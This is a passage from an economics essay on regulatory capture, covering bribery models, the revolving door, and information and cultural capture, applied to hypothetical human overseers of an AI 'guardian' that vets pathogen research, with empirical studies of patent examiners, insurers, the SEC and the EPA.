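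In Laffont and Tirole's theory, pressure from opponents of that kind can add to pressure from the firm, whereas in Becker's theory the two offset each other. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the environmentalists "objective accomplices" because both want evidence hidden. The firm wants to hide proof that its costs are low, and the environmentalists want to hide proof that its costs are high, since that proof would lead the legislature to approve more production. Neither group's offer cancels the other's, and the legislature has to reward the agency for reporting either finding.

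Suppose that without evidence the public would tolerate a quarter of the pathogen exemption, and that this quarter is worth $3 billion to the firms. Proof of danger would cost them that $3 billion, so at λ = 3 the public would have to offer a reward of $0.75 billion for publishing it. A movement against all such research would want to hide proof of safety, because that proof would open the way to the other three quarters of the exemption. If preventing that is worth $2 billion to the movement, and its λ is also 3, the public would have to offer a second reward of $0.5 billion for publishing proof of safety.

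Stronger environmentalists can even make the firm richer. The legislature allows more output when it has no evidence, so that environmentalists gain less from hiding proof of high costs. Each saving in unit cost is worth more at higher output, so the legislature demands more savings, and the low-cost firm's rent rises. This result holds only if the legislature cannot do without the firm. If it can, pressure from environmentalists may lead it to close the firm. The firm can also lose from its own power to bribe the agency, because the legislature responds by cutting its rent below what it would have earned if bribery were impossible.

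### Three assumptions

Some evidence supports parts of this theory. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, American telephone companies under price caps, which let a firm keep what it saves, charged less and earned more than companies whose prices followed their costs. That fits the trade-off between savings and rents, although more efficient companies may also have preferred price caps. The finding does not show that firms reward regulators for withholding evidence. Moss and Carpenter call the weakness of the evidence on capture generally "an open secret in the field". For the overseers of a guardian, the model is best used to work out what follows from its assumptions, three of which are doubtful.

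Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature is benevolent. They admit that this is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence legislators too, but defend it as a first step. They suggest that the "agency" could stand for a regulator together with the committee that supervises it, with the rest of Congress as the legislature. A companion paper, Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), drops the assumption. In its model, well-meaning founders write a constitution, but they cannot foresee every case, so they must give later officials a vague mandate. If those officials were benevolent, limiting their powers could only do harm. Real constitutions and laws limit which industries officials may regulate and with what tools, and require them to hold hearings and share what they learn. Laffont and Tirole attribute these limits to distrust. Their model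 also relies on watchdogs, such as consumers and the press, who may find hard evidence of wrongdoing and take it to court.

A guardian's mandate would be a constitution of this kind. Its founders could require the overseers to publish evidence and let courts enforce the requirement. But publication would be risky if the governments receiving the evidence were captured. Laurence Tai, in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models an agency that protects the public by keeping information from political leaders. Withholding evidence may then be part of a design to limit the capture of elected officials. Overseers who kept a finding from a government in the pay of the twelve firms could likewise be serving the public, though they would look just like captured overseers.

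Much of what regulators report is too hard to verify to fit the assumption that officials can hide evidence but cannot forge it. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator who must spend money to produce a good estimate of a firm's costs. The firm offers a less accurate estimate for free. The government can see that it has received a report but cannot judge its quality, so the regulator passes on the firm's estimate and keeps the research money. Both gain without having to promise each other anything. One of the paper's examples is the 1974 American rule on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The workplace safety agency relied on industry consultants who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

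Soft evidence also undermines the reward, because overseers offered $3 billion for publishing a finding of danger would be tempted to invent one if nobody could check it.

No court will enforce a bribe, so side deals between firms and overseers need some other way to hold, a problem Tirole raised from the start. One way is reputation. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a firm that visibly hires lenient officials shows later officials that it keeps its promises. If overseers trust the firms less, bribing them to stay silent is harder. For example, if they thought the firms would keep their word only half the time, a promise of $3 billion would be worth $1.5 billion to them, and the reward for disclosing evidence could fall to match.

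The model also assumes officials are purely selfish. Tirole later relaxed this assumption in work with Eric Maskin, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes. In that work, some officials want to leave a good legacy and do best with wide discretion, while selfish ones need tight control, and the public cannot be sure which kind it has appointed. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* goes further, arguing that giving the middle layers of an organisation more discretion can itself prevent collusion. So the advice to limit officials' discretion is not safe in every setting. The model also leaves out intimidation, which Dal Bó (2006) covers in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the field. If the firms could also threaten the overseers with $1 billion worth of harm, the reward would have to rise from $3 billion to $4 billion.

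### When the evidence comes from the guardian

Regulators often find no evidence, so a regulator that withholds evidence can plausibly claim to have found none. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's chance of finding proof, p, depends on its budget. For a superintelligent guardian, p might be close to 1, which would make that claim harder to believe.

Suppose everyone knows p, the overseers hide every finding of danger, and the firms see to it that every finding of safety comes out. Silence then means either that the work is unsafe or that it is safe and the guardian could not prove it. After hearing nothing, the public should put the chance of danger at

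0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p))

| How often the guardian finds the answer (p) | Chance of danger, given silence |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

The exemption stops being worthwhile above 15%, which corresponds to a p of about 37%. If the guardian finds the answer more often than that, a public that reasons correctly will refuse the exemption whenever the overseers say nothing, and the firms will gain nothing from the silence they paid for. The public's own reasoning would lead it to the rule of granting no exemption without proof of safety.

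One way overseers can restore their cover is never to ask the guardian the question. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, study deals of this sort, in which a supervisor takes a payment to stop looking. The overseers then have no finding to hide, and outsiders may not know that anyone should have asked. Asking a guardian would presumably cost very little, so the overseers could not blame a tight budget, as an ordinary agency might.

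The other way is to keep nearly everything secret. Some of the guardian's findings about pathogens would be dangerous to publish even when the news was good, because they might show how to make a pathogen. If the overseers withheld 80% of the findings of safety for this reason, the chance of danger given silence would be only 12% even if p were 1, and the exemption would survive. The firms could therefore gain a great deal by lobbying for broad secrecy, without asking the overseers to hide any particular finding.

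An agency in the model cannot forge proof, but overseers could order an obedient guardian to write a false report. Outsiders could catch some forgeries, for instance by repeating an experiment. Where they could not, the overseers could sell false assurances of safety as well as silence, and the rule requiring proof of safety would no longer protect anyone. To keep the evidence hard, the mandate would have to forbid the guardian to state falsehoods, no matter who ordered it to. Watchdogs would help less than they do in Laffont and Tirole's second paper, because no newspaper or consumer group could match the guardian's research. A second official body with its own access to the guardian would help more, because the firms would have to buy its silence too.

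Cryptography can reveal that a finding exists without revealing what it is. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system for American court orders that let the police obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders so as not to alert suspects, then forget to unseal them. Under the proposal, a court would post a cryptographic commitment to a public ledger that nobody can erase. The commitment hides the order but prevents the court from swapping in a different one later. The court could also post the date on which the seal expires, and the system can compute totals across all courts without exposing any single case. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose similar tools for cases in which the law itself is secret, as the overseers' rulings on their mandate might be.

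A guardian could post a commitment for every question the overseers asked it and every answer it gave. Outsiders would then know how many findings the overseers were withholding, and for how long. If each entry also named its subject, everyone could see whether the overseers had ever asked about the twelve firms' work. But as Frankle and colleagues point out, no technology can guarantee that the entries in a log match what happened. An obedient guardian would leave out a finding if its overseers told it to, so the duty to log would have to be in the mandate, where the overseers could not suspend it.

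## Jobs after office and the revolving door

An overseer who hides a finding for the twelve biotechnology firms has to trust them to pay afterwards, because no court will enforce the deal. A well-paid job after office can make that trust reasonable. The revolving door, or movement between an overseeing body and the groups its decisions affect, is usually legal and easy to observe. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm prefers the revolving door to bribery for that reason.

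### Why a job works better than a bribe

In the model, one firm lasts indefinitely and deals with a succession of experts, who each serve a single term at a regulatory agency. Every term runs the same way:

1. The expert checks whether the firm's latest product is safe. If it is dangerous, the expert finds proof. If it is safe, there is nothing to find.
2. The expert reports to the government. The expert may hide proof of danger but cannot forge it.
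3. The government allows the product unless the report contains proof of danger.
4. The expert leaves the agency, and the firm decides whether to offer a job and at what salary.

If the firm pays more than the going rate to every expert who reported nothing adverse, a new expert can see from earlier experts' careers that a quiet term leads to a good job. The firm and the expert need never discuss it. The firm also has a reason to keep paying, because if it fails even once to reward a quiet expert, later experts will notice and start publishing whatever they find.

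A firm cannot build this kind of reputation with secret bribes, because later experts do not know whether it paid the last one. The firm therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise to pay, so experts expect this and will not believe the promise. Paying in advance does not help either, since an expert who already has the money has no further reason to hide the evidence. Experts could tell their successors which firms had paid, but in the model they stop doing so if sending the message has any downside for them, and a leaked message could ruin the sender.

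A visible bribe might start an investigation, but if the firm hires a former official, it can tell a court that it wanted the official's expertise. Whistleblower protection is also of little use when there was no conversation to report.

Some officials make explicit deals over jobs. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who was sentenced to nine months in jail for inflating the price of a fleet of aircraft leased from Boeing, her future employer. De Chiara and Schwarz focus on cases that would never reach a court.

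### How much the firms can credibly promise

Let G be the firm's gain from one permission, q the chance that damaging evidence exists, and δ the firm's patience, meaning what a dollar next term is worth to it today. Let P be the premium, meaning how much more the job pays than the expert could earn elsewhere. For simplicity, assume experts can hide any evidence they find.

When the time comes to pay, the firm can save P by breaking its word. If it pays, the arrangement continues, and is worth an average of qG − P in each later term. The firm gains G only in the terms when an expert hides something, but pays P in every term, because a quiet expert may simply have found nothing. The promise is credible if

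P ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × (qG − P)

which simplifies to

P ≤ δqG

In the guardian's case, if the twelve firms act as one and a new pathogen exemption, worth $12 billion, comes up each term with a 10% chance of being unsafe, the largest credible premium is $1.08 billion when δ is 0.9 and $0.6 billion when δ is 0.5. Both are well below the $3 billion that the firms could deliver in Laffont and Tirole's model, where side deals always hold, so a smaller reward would keep an overseer honest than in that model.

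The firms waste most of this money on overseers who had nothing to hide. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that the firm cannot tie the salary to whether the product was really dangerous. With a guardian, that might change. The guardian could keep a record of what it told each overseer, and later overseers could look it up. The firms could then pay only for silence that later overseers were able to confirm, and the condition would become

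P ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × q(G − P)

| What the firms reward | Largest credible premium, δ = 0.9 | Largest credible premium, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every term with no adverse report | $1.08 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Only silence that later overseers can confirm | $5.7 billion | $1.1 billion |

A complete archive that overseers could read and the public could not would therefore make the firms' promises more believable.

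These figures are upper limits, and the firms would rarely need to pay so much. The premium only has to outweigh the guilt and risk the overseer takes on by hiding the evidence. If the overseer considers these equivalent to losing $10 million, a premium just above $10 million is enough. The firms can credibly promise that amount as long as δ is above about 0.008. They have so much at stake that even very impatient firms could keep their word. One firm acting alone, with $1 billion to gain, could credibly promise up to $90 million at a δ of 0.9.

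Patience matters more when the stakes are small or the firm rarely deals with the agency. If δ is 0.9 a year but an exemption comes up only once a decade, δ over the decade is about 0.35, and the twelve firms' ceiling falls from $1.08 billion to about $0.42 billion.

The arrangement can survive even if everyone suspects it, because a public that counts only dollars would still prefer captured overseers to a flat ban.

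### A ban that depends on the report

A government could stop all this by banning every former expert from the industry. But firms would lose people who understand the rules, and the agency might have to pay more to recruit staff who could no longer expect an industry salary later. De Chiara and Schwarz recommend banning only experts who reported nothing adverse. An expert who published proof of danger could take any job. The firm could then no longer reward silence with a job, and nobody would suspect it of rewarding an expert whose report had just lost it a permission. If finding evidence takes effort, the rule also gives experts a reason to look for it.

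For the pathogen exemption, this rule would be only slightly milder than a full ban. The work is safe nine times out of ten, so the rule would bar nine in ten honest overseers for having found nothing. It would still be better than tolerating capture, unless each departing overseer would add more than about $7.6 billion to the industry. If former overseers were that valuable, then under De Chiara and Schwarz's model it would be better to reward adverse reports, or to tolerate capture if the rewards cost too much.

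Overseers would also make many rulings, so the ban would need a rule for combining them. With two independent rulings, a ban that lifts only if both reports are adverse would lift for 1% of honest overseers, and one that lifts if either report is adverse would lift for 19%. De Chiara and Schwarz find that early reports are a better test than late ones. If only the last report counted, an expert could hide evidence early on, publish some at the end and still take the job.

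A temporary version of the rule already exists in the United States, where procurement officials may not accept pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a certain size. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest similar rules for patent examiners and for the outside experts who advise on drug approvals. They also describe several ways the ban could fail:

- Some reports are neither clearly favourable nor clearly adverse.
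- An expert who can forge evidence might invent a danger in order to escape the ban.
- A firm that badly wants to hire experts might neglect safety, since it could only hire those who had found something wrong.
- Firms could pay former experts through law firms or think tanks, or take turns hiring each other's regulators.
- If the firm has some way to make secret deals hold, closing the revolving door may send it back to bribery.

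### Patents, insurers and credit ratings

The most detailed evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years to join the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start on up to $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

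Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners could not have produced this gap by choosing easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit. The gap also remained after controls for how generous each examiner was and how good each firm's applications were.

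Other results make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's patents and later joined it because they admired its work. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might well have applied for jobs. Unlike examiners who stayed in government, they favoured firms near their old universities, a preference that probably dated from before they joined the office. The gap was about 16 percentage points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and about 7 points when hiring was weak. The patents that went to future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

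Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires an agreement, since an examiner may just avoid annoying people who might soon offer a job. This fits De Chiara and Schwarz's account of how capture can happen without a conversation. It does not show that the law firms were deliberately building a reputation for rewarding leniency, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require that or something like it.

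Insurance commissioners have far more power than patent examiners. Each American state has one, who decides when to examine an insurer's finances and what to do about the results. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, and found that 37% later worked in the industry. These commissioners carried out 9% fewer examinations per year in office. They were also 13.6% less likely to order the early examinations used when an insurer looks troubled, and their examinations were 7% less likely to make the insurer correct its accounts. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in these commissioners' states overstated their capital by up to 10%.

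The commissioners became stricter after states tightened their laws on such moves, which suggests that the prospect of a job was affecting their decisions, and not only that lenient people are more likely to want industry jobs. Tenekedjieva also checked whether they made up for the missing examinations with other penalties, and found that they imposed fewer of most kinds.

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but they judge other firms much as a regulator does. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts about to leave gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. This pattern looks more like a favour to one employer than like the patent examiners' general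 friendliness towards firms that might hire them.

The broadest evidence covers the whole American federal government. According to *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026), Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2025) used payroll records on 22 million employees and a salary threshold above which the law restricts officials' later jobs. Officials who want to keep an industry job open have a reason to stay below the threshold, even if they must turn down a pay rise. In agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, an estimated 49% of regulators responded to this incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay. Officials who moved to industry had also started fewer enforcement actions and written rules that were cheaper to comply with.

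That description of the most exposed agencies would fit a guardian's overseers well. But the finding is better evidence that officials respond to the prospect of future jobs than that the public loses as a result, because fewer enforcement actions and cheaper rules are not necessarily worse for the public.

*A Regulator's Career Option* uses these results to support a model in which a future job resembles a financial option on the regulated firm. The official gains if the firm does very well, but can work elsewhere if it fails. An overseer hoping to join one of the twelve firms would similarly share in the profits of a risky line of research but not its financial losses, though a pandemic would still endanger everyone.

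### When toughness pays

The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter. In 1995, the economists Che and Salant each published a model of how this could happen. If firms hire officials for their expertise, ambitious officials have a reason to acquire more of it while in office, and a tough record is a good way to demonstrate it.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested this on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, these lawyers had won more than their colleagues. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher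 still. Moving from a typical firm to one at the 75th percentile for this kind of work went with 28% higher damages, as well as a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

Some results point the other way. Lawyers who joined specialist firms had weaker outcomes on some measures if they had been based in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. The data also cover only cases that the SEC filed, so they would miss a lawyer who did a company a favour by dropping an investigation. This is a serious gap when applying the study to a guardian, because overseers could most easily help the twelve firms by never asking about their work.

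In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found both effects in the same group, 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, by studying 24,406 of their ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When an analyst's chance of getting one rose by one standard deviation, for reasons such as a hiring boom at the banks, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

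Analysts did not improve their chances of joining a bank by being optimistic in general, but they did improve their chances at a particular bank by being optimistic about its deals. According to ProMarket, departing analysts also rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's. So the banks as a whole rewarded accuracy, while each bank could benefit from favouritism. Similarly, patent examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations overall, even though they granted weaker patents to their future employers.

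In Brazilian health purchasing, the effect of the revolving door depended on which way people moved, according to De Chiara and Schwarz's account of Barbosa and Straub's *The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement* (2017). Civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought goods at lower prices, which fits the idea that they were showing off their skill. Those who had come from suppliers bought more from their old employers, and at higher prices. Research that the McCombs School of Business describes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* also found favouritism towards former employers, which faded over time. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

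Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, argue that senior federal regulators regulate and enforce energetically to show private employers that they are competent. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, by Kalmenovitz and other colleagues, that officials who left for industry had enforced less. Seniority may explain part of the difference, since employers can more easily see what a senior official has done. More activity does not necessarily mean more protection, because an overseer who planned to sell advice on the mandate would benefit from making it complicated.

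### Skill or connections

A firm may also hire former officials for the people they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former government staff who became lobbyists. Tenekedjieva summarises this and a later study as evidence that the private sector hired former congressional staff more for their connections than for their expertise. The employer benefits from these connections after the official has left government. An official who hopes to sell them has no particular reason to be strict or lenient with industry, but does have a reason to stay friendly with colleagues and help allies into good positions.

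Emery and Faccio looked for such benefits in government contracts. They examined the careers of 420,153 people in senior posts at 12,869 companies and found that more than half of the companies employed someone who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies. After hiring an official who had left an agency within the past two years, a company was 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year. Hiring someone who had been out of government for longer made no difference.

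Emery and Faccio think that firms hired officials mainly for their up-to-date knowledge, and they count personal connections as part of that knowledge. They found less evidence that the jobs were rewards for past favours. Companies were more likely to win contracts in the year before hiring an official, but this was not linked to the most powerful officials, who had the most to offer. A company might also hire a former official because it already expects more business with the agency, so the figures do not prove that hiring wins contracts.

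Former officials' knowledge cost the government money. After hiring a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. The renegotiations were concentrated in simpler contracts, where unforeseen complications are a less convincing explanation. An official can therefore be honest in office and still help an employer at the public's expense afterwards.

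### What a guardian's overseers would have to sell

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency. Several differences between the studies may explain why.

The effect of the revolving door seems to depend largely on whether the future employer gains directly from a lenient decision. SEC lawyers mostly moved to law firms, which wanted good litigators and were not themselves on trial. Patent examiners joined the firms whose applications they had judged, and insurance commissioners joined the industry they had supervised. The twelve biotechnology firms would be in the insurers' position, since each would have $1 billion at stake in the overseers' decision.

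Employers can also reward skill only if they can see it. Damages in a court case are public, and Moody's has a separate team that corrects mistaken ratings. Employers have much less to judge when an insurance examination never took place. Many of the overseers' rulings would be secret, and the guardian would do most of the technical work. A strict ruling might therefore reveal little about an overseer's own ability, but the firms would know who had renewed their exemption.

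Review by colleagues makes favours harder to grant. Cox and Thomas (2019) argue in *Revolving Elites* that individual SEC staff have little room to favour anyone because their ordinary work is so collaborative and passes through so many levels of review. They see more danger in the leaders who set the agency's agenda. At the patent office, by contrast, supervisors approve most junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny. Overseers would set the guardian's agenda themselves, and nobody would review their choices unless the mandate created a second body to do so.

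Employers would value former overseers for their rare knowledge of the guardian, but that alone would not make overseers strict. Suppose employers would pay any former overseer $5 million a year, whatever that person had decided in office. An overseer offered $15 million a year for a quiet term would still gain $10 million a year by staying silent. The most valuable knowledge might also be what the public would least want sold, such as which findings the overseers had withheld or which questions nobody had yet asked the guardian. Emery and Faccio's results suggest that such knowledge would lose its value quickly, so firms would most want to hire people who had just left.

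The overseers themselves therefore seem more likely to be lenient than tough. Their staff may do better, because specialists who tested the guardian's findings, and whose mistakes others could later catch, would be more like Kempf's analysts. Barring them from every industry job might weaken their incentive to do the work well. For rating analysts, Kempf suggests a narrower rule that would only stop them from joining firms they had recently rated.

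## Influence through expertise and shared outlook

An overseer who would refuse any bribe and does not want to work in industry can still end up ruling for the twelve biotechnology firms. The firms may supply most of what the overseer knows about the work, or most of the people whose judgement the overseer trusts. Information capture means steering officials by controlling the evidence they rely on or flooding them with it. Cultural capture means steering them through shared identity, status and relationships, which Engstrom (2013) describes as the "creeping colonization of ideas". Neither kind of capture requires a reward, and the officials need not hide anything.

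### More than an agency can read

In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule must usually invite comments from anyone and consider all of them. From the 1970s, Congress and the courts widened the public's access to these decisions, to put an end to private deals between officials and industry. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that the reforms had a side effect, because nobody has to keep a comment short or readable. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, sometimes down to the margins and font size, but agencies must take whatever arrives. Wagner calls this "filter failure" and describes how it can give one group control:

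1. A well-funded group sends the agency a stream of letters, studies and technical objections. It has good reason to include everything, since it can usually sue only over points it raised in its comments.
2. The record grows longer and more specialised, so that other groups need more time and expertise to follow it.
3. Groups with little money drop out. They can no longer afford to take part, and the issues have become too obscure to explain to their donors.
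4. The agency has only one side's material left, and only that side is threatening to sue. Nobody is pointing out which of its claims are weak.

This kind of influence can sway even officials who are determined to resist it. Wagner thinks it can also occur when the dominant group is not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would exclude that case, though the public might lose just as much.

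Suppose the twelve firms send the overseers 60,000 pages of containment data. A specialist reading 300 pages a day would need 200 working days to finish. With $12 billion at stake, the firms could easily afford to produce the data, while a public-health charity might have to drop its other work to answer it.

### Whose comments change the rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and that other comments did not. Business influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. Businesses seem to have a similar advantage when the White House budget office reviews agencies' rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the office reviewed. Rules were more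 likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. The EPA has a reputation for resisting bribes and cosy relationships, so any tilt towards industry was more likely to come from the rulemaking process itself. Before publishing a draft rule, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. In an earlier study quoted in the paper, a company official described spending about nine months on 300 pages of draft regulation and supporting material, which the company submitted before the agency had really started. After the EPA published its drafts, industry filed 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups filed 4%. Of the significant changes the EPA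 then made, 83% weakened the rule.

The weaker rules were not necessarily worse. An agency that expects pressure may begin with a stricter draft than it wants, and some of industry's objections were presumably correct. One EPA official said that without industry's help the agency would write rules "that are ridiculous because we don't fully understand" the businesses. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators who depend on business for specialised information may seem to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. In some cases the public still does better under such regulators than under a ban or no regulation.

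More recent work raises doubts about how much the comments themselves matter. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched them to 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Within any one rulemaking, however, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion, and most of the revisions were to obligations on which nobody had commented. There was also no clear difference within a rulemaking between organisations and individuals, though Fan and Yao had to guess the type of commenter from the comments' titles. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no corresponding change to the rule.

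Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because only some parties have the resources to find an obligation and contest it. The 84 informal contacts before a draft appears may therefore matter more than the formal comments afterwards. For a guardian's overseers, the equivalent stage would be when they decide what to ask the guardian.

### The evidence that reaches AI regulators

Wei and colleagues, among others, have warned that AI companies could capture their regulators, who depend on them for technical knowledge. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten American agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

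Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except individuals, which suggests that they were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

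Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work, either. More than half of the commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for about 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues therefore see the risk in a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, and find "little support" for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

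However, their method could miss the flooding that Wagner describes. They compared comments at equal length, which removes the effect of volume, and they left out the reports and articles that commenters attached. They also could not measure whether any of the evidence influenced the regulators. As they acknowledge, AI companies also have large advantages in lobbying, in testifying to Congress and in the media.

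### Identity, status and relationships

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) tries to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Many of the regulators may have sincerely believed that freer markets would serve the public. Kwak, a law professor, suggests three reasons why they accepted this belief so easily when others disputed it at the time.

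People trust members of their own group. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. Before 2010, no American agency existed mainly to protect consumers from banks, so few people became bank regulators for that purpose. That year, staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial company. An official from the company's usual regulator was also there, and said "No, I'm one of you" when a company executive mistook the official for one of the visitors.

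People also defer to those with high status, even on matters unrelated to that status. Kwak mentions a society that listens more to great turtle hunters than to other people, even on public affairs. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and Nobel prizewinners in economics supported many of their ideas. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new one with famous supporters.

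Finally, regulators find it hard to rule against people they meet all the time. In early 2011, the head of the American derivatives regulator counted 475 meetings with outsiders over five months, and estimated that more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations. Even one meeting can have an effect. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a friendly discussion at the Treasury where, according to Kwak, the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Waldman left with more sympathy for the officials there, and called this a slight corruption.

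An official under these influences may weigh every argument honestly, but give some of them extra weight because of who made them. The resulting belief can be harder to change than a position bought with a bribe. A better offer would win over a bribed official, but not one who sincerely holds the belief and may not know where it came from. Kwak expects industries to rely more on cultural capture as bribery becomes harder, so strict rules on payments and jobs would not be enough to protect a guardian's overseers.

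### Telling capture from persuasion

Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part of writing the chapter was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. An overseer who likes the firms' scientists and agrees with them may agree because they are right. Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Psychologists can separate people's motives by experiment, but he doubts this would be practical for real regulatory decisions.

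The best available test would compare officials with different backgrounds or social ties who judge similar cases. If an argument persuades on its merits, it should work about equally well on friends and strangers. For example, suppose an agency assigns 200 applications at random, half to officials who once worked with the applicants and half to officials who did not:

| | Applications | Approved | Approved and later found dangerous |
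|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without ties | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Officials with ties | 100 | 65 | 8 |

Because the assignment is random, the two sets of applications should be about equally good. The officials with ties approved 15 more applications, including 6 more that were dangerous. If the extra approvals had all been safe, the ties might simply have given those officials useful knowledge. The agency should also check how the same officials treat applicants they have never met, in case they are lenient with everyone.

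Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners came close to this design because applications were assigned to examiners almost at random. But the examiners who favoured firms near their old universities were those who later left for private law firms, so they could have been lenient because they were attached to the place or because they hoped to get a job there.

The test would be harder to apply to a guardian's overseers, who would be few and might make only a handful of comparable rulings. It also cannot detect a bias that all the officials share, since there would be no unbiased official to compare them with. An experiment could avoid the problem of small numbers by giving the same evidence to many outside scientists, with the firms' names on half the copies and a critic's name on the rest. Even a clear result would show influence but not necessarily capture, unless the firms had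 cultivated the relationships to gain influence.

### Deciding which dangers count

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when officials resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and when the issues are too technical for officials to judge easily. All of these conditions would probably apply to the pathogen exemption. Overseers who understood the subject would have trained and published with scientists who now work for the twelve firms, and the firms could truthfully say that they make vaccines.

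The overseers would depend especially heavily on other people's judgement about speculative dangers, because nobody has accident records for a virus that does not exist yet. Suppose they consult ten risk experts. Seven have worked with the firms and put the chance of danger at 4%, while the other three put it at 30%. The average is 11.8%, below the 15% at which the expected loss exceeds the gain, so the overseers grant the exemption. With five experts from each camp, the average would be 17% and they would refuse. The firms could get the exemption this way even if every expert were sincere, as long as they had employed or funded most of the field.

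Moss and Carpenter describe indirect capture, in which an industry captures the professions that supply an agency with information, expertise and even appointees. The economist Luigi Zingales has examined whether this has happened to academic economists.

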